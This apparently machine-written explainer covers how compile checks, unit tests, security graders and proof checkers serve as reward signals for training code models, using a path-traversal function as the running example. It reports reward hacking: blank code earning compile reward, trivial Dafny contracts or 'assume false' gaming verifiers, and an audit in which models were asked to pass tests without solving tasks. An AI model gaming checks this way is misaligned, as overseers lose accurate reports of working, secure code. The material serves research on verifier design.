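# Compiler verdicts and security grades as training signals for code models

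## Background: how a code model learns from automatic verdicts

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and for a given task it could write many different programs, each with some probability. The people who train the model need to know which of these programs are good, but there are far more than anyone could read. So they use verifiers, which are procedures that automatically return a verdict on a program.

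The easiest verdict to obtain is the compile check, in which a compiler, a type checker or an interpreter's parser checks whether a program is well formed. Unit tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A security grader is a verifier whose verdict is "secure" or "insecure". It may be a static analyzer (a tool that looks for weaknesses in source code without running it), a trained model, or an attack that runs against the program.

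### One function in five versions

Suppose a task asks for a Python function that joins a reports folder with a given file name and returns the file. The obvious answer is short:

```python
import os
REPORTS = "/srv/app/reports"

def read_report(name):
    with open(os.path.join(REPORTS, name)) as f:
        return f.read()
```

This version, C, works for `march.txt`. But given `../config/keys.txt`, it returns a file that was never a report, because `../` means "the folder above". An absolute path such as `/etc/passwd` also gets outside the reports folder, because `os.path.join` discards the folder when its second part is an absolute path. MITRE's *CWE-22* illustrates this problem with a very similar script.

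That document is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered types of software and hardware weakness published by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. The number is only an identifier. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which external input directs a program to a file outside its permitted folder. It is common and serious enough to rank sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). But MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances" could contribute to a vulnerability.

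Version D repairs the fault by working out the real location first and refusing anything outside the folder:

```python
def read_report(name):
    root = os.path.realpath(REPORTS)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, path]) != root:
        raise ValueError("outside the reports folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The other versions fail in simpler ways. A is the same as D but lacks the colon at the end of its `def` line, so Python cannot parse it. B has D's path check but returns only the first line of the file. E ignores the name and always returns an empty string.

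| Version | Parses? | Passes its tests? | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing colon | no | no | nothing to judge |
| B: returns only the first line | yes | no | yes |
| C: lets `../` leave the folder | yes | yes | no |
| D: works and rejects such names | yes | yes | yes |
| E: always returns an empty string | yes | no | yes |

The compile check separates A from the other four but gives those four the same result. The tests separate C and D from the rest, but not from each other. A security verdict separates C from D, but it gives E the same mark as D, since a function that never opens a file never leaks one. Only the tests and the security verdict together single out D.

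The table assumes that the verifiers make no mistakes and that the tests use ordinary names and a file with several lines. If the only sample file were empty, E would pass.

### Three uses of a verdict

The first use of verdicts is to choose training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example programs token by token, so the choice of examples determines what it learns to imitate. Filtering by the compile check would drop A and keep B, C, D and E. Filtering by the tests would keep only C and D, and the model would then be trained to reproduce a path traversal vulnerability.

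The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale filtering for an open model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. An agent acted as the user, tried to run the code or commands in a proposed answer, and used compiler output, runtime errors and changes in the environment to judge whether the answer helped. The team excluded from the training data any answers that did not work. It also used test verdicts to create tasks. It planted bugs in working repositories and kept a bug only if existing tests failed with it and undoing the change resolved the failure. This produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages.

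In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model (called the policy in this literature) writes its own programs. A verifier checks them, a rule converts each verdict into a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write programs with high rewards. This rule can be very simple. A teaching script in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves a program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or time out.

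With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is the probability that the verifier accepts what the policy writes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, point out that this probability is the same whether the accepted programs are correct or only pass the verifier's check. Unlike filtering, which works on a fixed collection, reinforcement learning has the policy write the next batch, so a fault that earns reward can turn up more often in later batches.

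The last use comes after training and does not change the model. The model writes several candidates for one request, and a verifier ranks them so that the user gets the best. Among the systems that *CodeMidas* (2026) surveys, CodeT chooses among programs by running them on generated tests and comparing how far their results agree, and R2E-Gym combines a trained verifier with one that executes the code.

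One verifier can be used in more than one place. In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) rewarded a small Python model when its code compiled. They also used the compiler's verdicts to train a discriminator, a two-layer network on top of the model that predicts whether a candidate will compile. In use, the model proposes several candidates and the system returns the one the discriminator rates most likely to compile.

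### Group-relative policy optimization

Many of the training experiments on code use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems with a model of 7 billion parameters. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each answer with other answers to the same question. For code, one round goes like this:

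1. Sample. The policy writes a group of programs for one task. Say it writes four, and they happen to be A, B, C and D.
2. Score. The verifier judges each one. With tests as the verifier, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1.
3. Subtract the group mean. The mean is 0.5, which leaves −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. These differences are the advantages.
4. Adjust. Training raises the probability of the tokens in programs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, within a limit on how much a single update can gain by moving.

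In symbols, for a group of $G$ programs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of program $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

*Ockhamareto* (2026) gives this simplified form. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 in this example, so the advantages would become −1, −1, +1 and +1. Real groups are larger. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, sampled 64 answers per question.

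C and D receive the same advantage because their test results are the same, and GRPO can only act on differences that the verifier detects within a group. If all four samples had been copies of C, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the task, no matter how dangerous the function was.

Adding a security result changes how the reward is calculated. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, with eight programs per group and a reward that was half test result and half security result. Their grader, FALCON, runs attack scripts against the program and checks the recorded traces for violations. In training, the security result is 0 if a trace contains a violation and 1 otherwise, even when the attacks yielded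 no evidence. The table below applies that formula to the four programs, assuming that A and B pass none of their tests and that an attack on C succeeds. Each cell gives the reward and then the advantage.

| Program | Compile check only | Tests only | Half tests, half security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → −0.75 | 0 → −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.125 |
| B | 1 → +0.25 | 0 → −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.125 |
| C | 1 → +0.25 | 1 → +0.5 | 0.5 → −0.125 |
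| D | 1 → +0.25 | 1 → +0.5 | 1 → +0.375 |

Now only D gains. The formula also gives C, which works but leaks files, the same score as A, which does not run. The designer decides how much function should count against security when setting the weights, and a verifier's results cannot settle that choice.

The method also gives every token in a program the same advantage, wherever the fault lies. B's path check is correct, but B fails its tests, so the update makes both the check and the bad return line less likely. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, addressed this by running a failing program beside a reference solution, finding the first point where the two diverged in meaning, and applying the advantage only to that stretch of code. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, their approach solved 82.1% of problems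 at the first attempt, 3.1 points more than plain GRPO, but took 18% more running time. The gain is modest, and the approach requires a trusted reference solution.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Reinforcement learning on a verdict alone gives a model no incentive to preserve anything the verdict does not measure. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a reward of +1 for code that compiled and −1 for code that did not, because a string of blanks compiles. In their code-completion task, the model had to finish a function whose opening sometimes compiled already, so almost any harmless ending would earn the reward. A policy could collect full reward without writing anything useful, much as E does with a security grader.

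Their remedy, which is a common one, was to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$r'(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy now gives to program $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under the frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own programs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so papers call the term a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* puts it in the training loss instead of the reward, with a $\beta$ of 0.04. The penalty also protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Without it, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the objective doesn't refer to the starting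 model, and the policy can lose abilities it had.

The strength of the penalty depends on $\beta$. Le and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and applied the penalty through the reward. At that value, a program that the policy is ten times as likely to write as the reference model loses about 0.002, and one that it is a million times as likely to write would lose about 0.014. By comparison, the security term is worth 0.5. Some developers leave the penalty out. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports training open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on code using GRPO without the penalty or the division by the standard deviation.

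The penalty cannot repair a bad verdict. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge". It limits the damage a flawed reward can do by limiting how far the policy may move, but within that limit training still optimizes the same flawed reward. Moya and colleagues prove a similar result. The penalty depends only on the policy and the verifier, and neither contains any information about which accepted programs are wrong, so the penalty cannot guarantee fewer wrong programs without also losing correct ones. In the file-reading example, if the starting model writes C nine times out of ten, a policy that stays close to it will still mostly write C.

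### What a security grade needs

Python's parser needs only the text of A to decide that it is malformed. In general, a compile check depends on the text and the toolchain (the compiler or interpreter with its settings and libraries), not on who will call the function, on what machine, or with what file names.

The risk from C depends on who calls it, even when the code is identical. If C runs behind a web page and visitors supply the file name, any visitor can read the server's configuration. If the only caller is a nightly job that passes twelve fixed names, nobody can make it open anything else. If the caller is an administrator who may already read every file on the machine, `../` gives them no new access. In its entry on path traversal, MITRE advises users of automated analysis to tune their tools to remove or downgrade findings that only an administrator or another privileged user could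 exploit, because the behaviour may be valid or, at worst, an ordinary bug.

So the text of C does not settle whether C is secure. FALCON also needs the project's files with the new code in place, attack inputs, a sandbox to run them in, and a record of what the program did. Even then, "secure" means only that the attacks Le and colleagues ran exposed no violation. They use a separate verdict, "no evidence", for a program that no valid attack exercised. A static analyzer or trained model given only the function has to assume a caller and an attacker, or ignore them. For any security grade, we therefore need to know which facts beyond the code it requires, and what happens to a model trained on it when the grader has to guess them.

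## What a compiler or interpreter decides

In the file-reading example, the compile check only rejected version A for a missing colon. In another language, successful compilation can show much more about a program, and papers that report compilation rates do not all measure the same thing. "It compiles" can refer to at least five separate verdicts.

Parsing checks whether the text follows the language's grammar. Name resolution checks whether every variable and function the program mentions exists. Type checking rejects operations on the wrong kind of value, such as dividing a string by a number. Linking joins the program to the libraries it calls and fails if a library lacks a function the program needs. Papers on "compiler feedback" often also include whether the program runs on some input without crashing, although this is a runtime check.

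| Verdict | Typical fault | Python | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | missing bracket | before execution | before execution | before execution |
| Name resolution | misspelt variable | when the line runs | before execution | before execution |
| Type checking | number added to a word | when the line runs | before execution, with loose rules | before execution, with strict rules |
| Linking | library lacks the function | when the import or call runs | mostly before execution | mostly before execution |
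| Running without a crash | division by zero | only by running | only by running, and some memory errors cause no crash | only by running |

If a programmer misspells `REPORTS` in version D, the file still parses, and Python raises a `NameError` when somebody calls the function. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen kinds of error in model-written Python. Only three (syntax, indentation and unclosed triple quotes) stop a program before it starts. Undefined names, wrong types and missing packages appear only during execution, unless the programmer adds type annotations and runs a separate checker such as mypy.

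TypeScript is JavaScript with declared types, which its compiler checks. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that, on average, 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript were type errors, which a parser alone would miss, and only 6% were syntax errors.

All the verdicts before execution are easy to get, because they need no test inputs or expected answers and the program never runs. A compile check is also repeatable, since the same text and toolchain give the same result. Running the program is more trouble. Liu and colleagues found that a generated program with a segmentation fault (an illegal memory access) could hang their whole testing process, so they moved each run into its own process.

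The verdict also has almost no label error, meaning cases where it differs from the truth, because the label records only whether a particular compiler release accepts a file, and running that release settles the question directly. Most of the remaining errors come from the surroundings, such as a missing header file, Python 2 code given to a Python 3 parser, or a program cut short by the length limit. Liu and colleagues treat truncation as a special case and penalize the whole program, since the last line isn't the cause of the error.

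### CompCoder

CompCoder, which Wang and colleagues built in 2022, is the simplest example of training on the compiler's verdict. They started from CodeGPT, a version of the language model GPT-2 with further training on code. They first fine-tuned it on example functions. In the second stage they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for code that compiled and −1 for code that didn't, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the third they trained the generator together with the discriminator, on candidates labelled by the compile check. They then alternated the second and third stages.

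They used `codeop`, a module in Python's standard library that checks syntax, as the compiler, so their compilation rate is the share of programs that parse.

For code completion they took 50,000 Python functions of 64 to 96 tokens, removed between 25 and 45 tokens from the end, and had the model write the rest. Averaged over those lengths, the compilation rate rose from 44.18% for CodeGPT to 89.18%. In a second task, writing a function from a description in English, it rose from 70.3% to 96.2%. The results for 25 missing tokens show where the gain came from:

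| System | Compilation rate (%) | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT after fine-tuning | 46.84 | 64.47 |
| with the discriminator in training only | 64.88 | 65.46 |
| with reinforcement learning only | 76.48 | 64.71 |
| with both in training | 83.14 | 64.43 |
| with both, and the discriminator choosing the output | 94.48 | 64.53 |

About 11 of the 48 points come from the last step, in which the discriminator ranks several candidates and picks one. A developer could gain at least as much by running the parser on every candidate, since it takes little compute and its result is not a guess.

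Edit similarity, which measures how few single-character changes would turn the output into the programmer's original function, hardly changed. Wang and colleagues read this as evidence that training did not damage the model's fluency, which seems fair, and it rules out the worst kind of cheating. But although twice as many functions parsed, the average output came no closer to the original. Wang and colleagues say that compilation rate "is not the whole story", and they ran no unit tests, so we can't know from this experiment how many of the functions worked.

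Besides using the drift penalty, Wang and colleagues guarded against blank output by counting it as a failure in the evaluation and setting a minimum length. This blocks empty answers but would not block a long comment, which also parses.

### More detail from the same tools

The next three systems tried to get more information out of each attempt. PPOCoder, introduced in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023), kept the +1 and −1 rewards for tasks without tests. Where tests existed, it gave −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test.

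Such a scale gives partial credit. Suppose a group of four samples has two copies of A, which does not parse, and two of B, which parses but fails its tests. With a plain test reward, all four score 0 and group-relative policy optimization gives the policy no learning signal. On the four-step scale, they score −1, −1, −0.3 and −0.3. The mean is −0.65, so B has an advantage of +0.35. This moves the policy towards programs that parse but fail their tests, which helps if some of them later turn out right. The scale still gives C and D the same score, +1.

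PPOCoder also added a comparison with a reference solution. One score counts how many parts of the reference's syntax tree (the nested structure a parser builds from the text) also appear in the generated program. Another does the same for data flow, the record of which variables supply the values of which others. Both add graded feedback to a signal that otherwise arrives only once, after the last token. They also favour programs built like the reference, so a correct solution with a different structure scores lower.

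PPOCoder raised the compilation rate of CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters, from 52.14% to 97.68% on Python completion. The share of completions identical to the original barely changed, going from 42.61% to 42.63%. CompCoder showed the same pattern on a different model. In translation between six programming languages, PPOCoder raised compilation rates by 6 to 22 points, depending on the language. On APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with tests, the reward included test results. A CodeT5 with 770 million parameters solved 1.74% of these problems at the first attempt with PPOCoder, compared with 1.30% without it.

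RLTF, the system of Liu and colleagues, uses the location in the error message to choose which tokens to penalize. If Python reports an undefined name on line 7, RLTF penalizes the tokens of line 7. It multiplies the penalty by the ratio of the program's length to the line's length, so that one bad line has as much weight in the update as a verdict on the whole program. For recursion errors and time-outs, it penalizes the entire program, because no single line is the cause. It penalizes no tokens for indentation errors, because the cause could be almost anywhere.

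The gain was small. With the 770-million-parameter CodeT5, first-attempt success on APPS was 1.37% with only a whole-program reward, 1.41% with the located penalties and 1.45% with a further reward for the share of tests passed. The mix of failures changed more. After training, fewer programs crashed or failed to parse, and more ran but gave a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method repairs compile and run-time errors more readily than errors of meaning.

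*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct with 6.7 billion parameters, and made two changes to training. The first is a curriculum in which the prompt initially includes most of a correct solution and the policy writes only the end. Each time the policy succeeds often enough, the prompt includes less of the solution, until the policy writes the whole program. The second change leaves out of the update any code that the tests did not execute. In one example from APPS, a test input ran only 75% of the solution. Without this change, the update would have adjusted the remaining quarter of the tokens based on a reward they had not affected.

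A C or Rust compiler checks the names and types on every line of an ordinary function, including branches that no test input reaches, so this static check can catch name and type errors that a test run would miss.

Dou and colleagues also trained the earlier methods on the same model and a cleaned version of APPS, which makes theirs the fairest comparison of the group. The model solved 29.2% of the problems before training, 31.7% after ordinary proximal policy optimization, 32.1% with PPOCoder, 32.7% with RLTF and 36.1% with StepCoder. PPOCoder and RLTF, which refine the reward, therefore gained a percentage point or less over ordinary proximal policy optimization. StepCoder, which makes the task easier to explore and restricts the update to executed code, gained 4.4 points. Dou and colleagues also found that compile errors were rarer than crashes and failed tests for every model they examined.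 In Python, where the compile check only parses the code, a model of this size has little left to learn from it.

### Checking types while the model writes

Developers have used the compile check in more modest ways, either to filter answers or as one input to a finer label. The Qwen team's filtering agent, for example, used compiler output to help decide which answers to discard. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model rewrite one line of a correct program, then compiled and tested the result to label the line good or bad. They trained a reward model on these labels to score programs line by line. With a small policy model, they report a pass rate 5.1% higher than with rewards for whole programs.

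Compilers check more in stricter languages such as Rust. Mündler and colleagues cite an evaluation on difficult Rust tasks in which 18% of programs from OpenAI's o1-mini, 27% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% from DeepSeek R1 failed to compile. Those models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Their own proposal is to check the code while the model is generating it. Before the model commits to a token, a checker tests whether the text so far could still be completed as a well-typed program. If it couldn't, the model has to choose another token. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it rejects every unfinished program. In their example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string. The checker searches for a chain of operations that leads from a number to a string, finds `.toString()`, and allows it. It rejects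 `, 10)`, the model's original choice, which would not have compiled.

This more than halved compilation errors on two sets of short problems, in tests with open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. The share of correct programs rose by 3.5% in relative terms when models wrote new code, and by 37% when they repaired code that did not compile. The median problem took 39% to 52% longer.

A larger re-test the following year, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite on correctness. It used the same checker and the same six models, with ten runs per setting on the main benchmark. Unconstrained generation produced more correct programs in almost every configuration. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters solved 82.3% of the problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Even its compilation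 rate was lower with the constraint, at 90.9% against 98.1%.

A difference in method probably explains much of this. Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only to a second attempt at programs that had failed to compile without it, while Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. The checker also covers only part of TypeScript. It doesn't support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that appear later in the file, so it rejects some valid code. When it blocks what the model would normally write next, the model produces improbable text instead and often keeps generating until it runs out of time or tokens.

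Biagiola and colleagues then varied how much of the language a syntax checker covered. A checker that accepted every valid program raised correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Checkers that covered only part of the language reduced correctness by as much as 97%. The low error rate of a real compiler therefore does not extend to a partial imitation, which rejects some valid programs and so has a false alarm rate like any other grader.

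### What the language lets a programmer declare

A type checker compares a program with the type declarations in it. Version C would declare that `name` and the result are both strings, which is true. Ordinary types don't record that a stranger on the internet chose the string, so the checker has no declaration about that to compare with the program.

Some languages let programmers declare more for the compiler to check. Rust's compiler tracks which variable owns each piece of memory and rejects any reference that could outlive the data it points to. In safe Rust, this prevents use after free (reading memory that the program has already given back), freeing the same memory twice, and data races, in which two threads touch the same data without coordination and at least one of them changes it. These are serious security faults in C, so Rust's compile check is a partial security verdict. However,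 code that a programmer marks `unsafe` escapes some of the rules, and Rust catches most out-of-range array accesses only at run time, by stopping the program.

Path traversal is not a memory error. A Rust translation of C compiles without complaint, and Rust's own function for joining paths discards the reports folder when it meets an absolute path, as Python's does. But a Rust programmer can declare more:

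```rust
pub struct ReportPath(PathBuf);

impl ReportPath {
    pub fn new(name: &str) -> io::Result<ReportPath> {
        // version D's check goes here
    }
}

pub fn read_report(path: &ReportPath) -> io::Result<String> {
    fs::read_to_string(&path.0)
}
```

The field inside `ReportPath` is private, so code outside this module can obtain a `ReportPath` only through `new`. The compiler now rejects any outside caller that passes a raw file name to `read_report`, so it can enforce across a whole project the rule that every outside caller goes through `new`. Whoever writes `new` must still get the check right, because the program would also compile if `new` merely joined the two paths.

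### Proof checkers and their contracts

A proof checker goes further by checking code against a contract, the programmer's statement of what a function must achieve. Dafny is a programming language with contracts built in, and Verus adds them to Rust. Dafny's verifier translates the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. If the proof succeeds, the contract holds for every permitted input, which testing a sample of inputs cannot establish. If it fails, the program may be wrong, or Z3 may have missed a valid proof.

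For the file-reading task, a first attempt at a contract might be that the path always begins with the reports folder:

```dafny
method Resolve(root: string, name: string) returns (path: string)
  ensures root <= path
```

In Dafny, `<=` between strings means "is a prefix of", so an implementation that returns `root + "/" + name` satisfies this contract, and the verifier can prove it. Given `../config/keys.txt`, it returns `/srv/app/reports/../config/keys.txt`, which begins with the right folder but points outside it. An implementation that ignores `name` and returns `root` also passes, much as version E satisfies a security grader. The verifier is correct in both cases, but the contract is wrong, and finding the mistake takes someone who knows who may supply `name` and how file systems interpret `..`.

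Reinforcement learning on proof verdicts is recent, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls this work "newer and thinner" than training on other checkable outcomes. *Re:Form* (2025) trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. Its first reward scheme gives credit for correct syntax and for specifications that the verifier finds consistent with the code. This saves a great deal of human annotation, but a specification can be consistent with faulty code by describing the fault. For version C, the specification "returns the contents of whatever file the joined path leads to" is accurate and describes the leak. A model could also earn the verification reward by writing `ensures true`, which is consistent with any program and closely resembles CompCoder's blank string.

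*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained on Dafny's verdicts both with a single attempt per task and with several turns in which the model received the verifier's feedback. This feedback can help a model complete a proof, but it can't help fix a contract that omits the attacker, because the verifier doesn't report the omission as an error.

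A policy can also tamper with the proof. In Dafny, the statement `assume false` makes everything after it provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. A trainer who rewards the verdict alone has to forbid such statements and stop the policy from weakening the contract. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, a separate audit of the submitted program can overrule the verifier. If the model writes the contract, a person or some independent check still has to determine whether it is the right one.

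### When correct compilation removes a safeguard

In all these cases the compiler or verifier leaves a security fault in place. It can also introduce one while doing its job properly. This C function signs a message with a secret key and then overwrites the key with zeros:

```c
void sign(const char *message, char *signature) {
    char key[32];
    load_key(key);
    compute(key, message, signature);
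    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
}
```

The programmer wants to erase the key from memory so that a later bug that exposes old memory can't reveal it. But `key` stops existing when the function returns, and nothing reads it after the `memset`, so an optimizing compiler may delete that line as wasted work, and common compilers do. The C standard permits this because it requires the compiled program to match the source only in observable behaviour, such as output, which doesn't include leftover bytes in memory that the program no longer uses. MITRE lists the problem as CWE-14.

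C programmers have remedies, such as `memset_explicit` in the 2023 C standard, which the compiler is not allowed to optimize away. These verdicts do little to teach a model to use them, because the version with `memset` and the version with `memset_explicit` both compile, both produce the right signature, and would receive the same reward. The source text alone doesn't determine whether the key survives, since the same file may wipe it in a debugging build and leave it in memory in the optimized build that users receive.

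## What unit tests add and what they miss

Unlike a compile check, a unit test can show whether a program does its job, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to include. Two ordinary tests for the file-reading task, written for the Python testing library pytest, might be:

```python
def test_returns_whole_file():
    assert read_report("march.txt") == "Sales rose.\nCosts fell.\n"

def test_missing_file():
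    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        read_report("april.txt")
```

Version B fails the first test because it returns only one line, and E fails both tests. C and D pass both. D's path check accepts a plain file name, so C and D open the same file. They differ when a name leads outside the reports folder, but neither test uses such a name. Adding tests with longer files or names with spaces would not reveal the difference.

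One more test would separate them:

```python
def test_outside_name():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        read_report("../config/keys.txt")
```

Somebody must already suspect the fault to write this test, and the test covers only one name. A version that refuses any name containing two dots would pass it and still open `/etc/passwd`. The test can also be too strict, because a version that raises `PermissionError` for the same name is just as safe as D but fails when the test requires `ValueError`. Both kinds of mistake are common in the test suites that developers use to train and rank code models.

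### Partial credit

PPOCoder's four-step reward scale, from −1 for a compile error to +1 for passing every test, came from the earlier *CodeRL* (2022). Most samples failed, so this scale alone would have penalized almost everything the model wrote, including programs better than its usual work. CodeRL therefore subtracted from each sample's score the score of the program the model would write by always choosing the most likely next token. It also trained a second network, the critic, to predict the test outcome, and used the critic's estimates to weight individual tokens.

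Reinforcement learning only slightly improved a CodeT5 model with 770 million parameters, raising the share of APPS problems it solved at the first attempt from 2.00% to 2.20%. The result fell to 1.36% without the subtraction and to 1.62% without the critic, so training with a badly scaled test reward made the model worse.

The scale also gives −0.3 both to a program that fails one test in twenty and to one that fails all twenty. Many later systems use an even coarser reward, 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. This reward often gives every program in a group the same score, which leaves group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) nothing to learn from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that typically 60% to 70% of groups gave no learning signal under this reward.

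Rewarding the share of tests passed, an obvious alternative to all-or-nothing reward, can work worse because most tests in a typical suite are easy. Suppose a suite has eighteen easy tests and two hard ones. A program that passes only the easy tests scores 18/20, while one that passes both hard tests but fails three easy ones scores 17/20. Training then favours the first program, although the second has solved the part that most samples get wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues found this imbalance in TACO, a collection of competition problems. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs written by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, passed it before training. For 53% of the problems, more than nine tenths of the tests were easy.

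Their method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight:

$$R = \sum_j w_j\, p_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta} .$$

Here $p_j$ is 1 if the program passes test $j$ and 0 if not, and $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass it. $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests in the suite have a similar pass rate. Dividing by this estimate makes eighteen equally easy tests count together about as much as one. The numerator lowers the weight of tests that most programs pass, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weight falls. The small constant $\delta$ keeps the division stable. VeRPO then adds a second reward for passing the whole suite.

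The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on competition problems from the website Codeforces. The model could revise its program up to three times after seeing the test results.

| Reward | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 31.61 |
| Share of tests passed | 29.41 |
| Share of tests passed, plus whole-suite reward | 35.75 |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's weights, plus whole-suite reward | 40.44 |

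On average across six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the all-or-nothing reward by 3.12 points when the model could revise its code and by 1.26 points when it had a single attempt. The largest gain was on Codeforces.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports mixed results for plain partial credit, which rewards a model for the share of tests it passes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward sped up early learning and slightly improved final first-attempt success. But when given many attempts at each problem, the model trained with an all-or-nothing reward solved more of them. The two versions of the model solved nearly the same training tasks, differing on only 97.

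Partial credit lets the model learn from more groups, but it can't add information that the tests lack, so C and D still earn the same reward.

### Wrong programs that pass

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for accepted but wrong programs in data that developers had already used for training. The main source was SWE-smith, a public collection of repair tasks made by injecting bugs into working repositories. Its makers released 5,016 trajectories (records of a coding agent's steps) and used them to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They kept a trajectory only if its final patch, the set of changes to the code, passed the task's tests.

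Each task also has a reference fix, which undoes the injected bug. Rajan took one trajectory per task from 12 repositories, leaving out patches identical to the reference. For each task, a language model wrote a short program that called the changed code on several inputs, and Rajan ran the program on both the patch and the reference fix. The comparison gave a usable result for 873 patches.

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
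|---|---|---|
| Differed from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differed on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by the first review | 60 | 6.9% |

A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, since two correct programs may order a list differently. In the first review, 91 of the 169 differences were judged harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue, the written bug description given to the agent, more closely than the reference did.

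All the reviewers were language models, and no person labelled any of the cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first review and marked 60 fixes as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong. The estimate is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must object and 10.5% if one objection is enough. The same family of models wrote the comparison programs, so the reviewers may share blind spots. The 12 repositories were also not a random sample. The 19.4% figure is more reliable in one respect, because it comes from running the code, but a model still decided which inputs the issue described.

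In R2E-Gym, a second public training set, 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) were judged wrong in the first review. In a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the figure was 9 of 384 (2.3%). Rajan calls this a lower bound because the review did not cover some of the differing patches.

Some of the wrong fixes were incomplete, such as a registry of syntax highlighters that loaded 400 of its 589 entries. Others worked only for the inputs in the tests. In two of the Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same code change, so a patch that did nothing about the issue could still earn full reward.

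Several were security faults. The OAuth protocol lets one application act for a user on another without learning the user's password, and its token endpoint is the address that issues the credentials. One accepted patch removed that endpoint's checks that requests use encrypted HTTPS connections and a permitted signature method. A client that meets both requirements would work the same without these checks, just as an ordinary file name can't distinguish C from D. An accepted patch in R2E-Gym sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website when the setting was supposed to prevent that.

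These rates describe what agents happened to write. Rajan also asked models to pass the tests of 49 tasks without solving them. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. When Sonnet 5.5 was not shown part of the reference fix, its rate was 32.0%. The same tests can therefore look fairly sound or very weak depending on which model tries to get past them. Tests written to attack the program itself can catch some faults that ordinary tests miss, but they are a different verifier with its own errors.

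### Correct programs that fail

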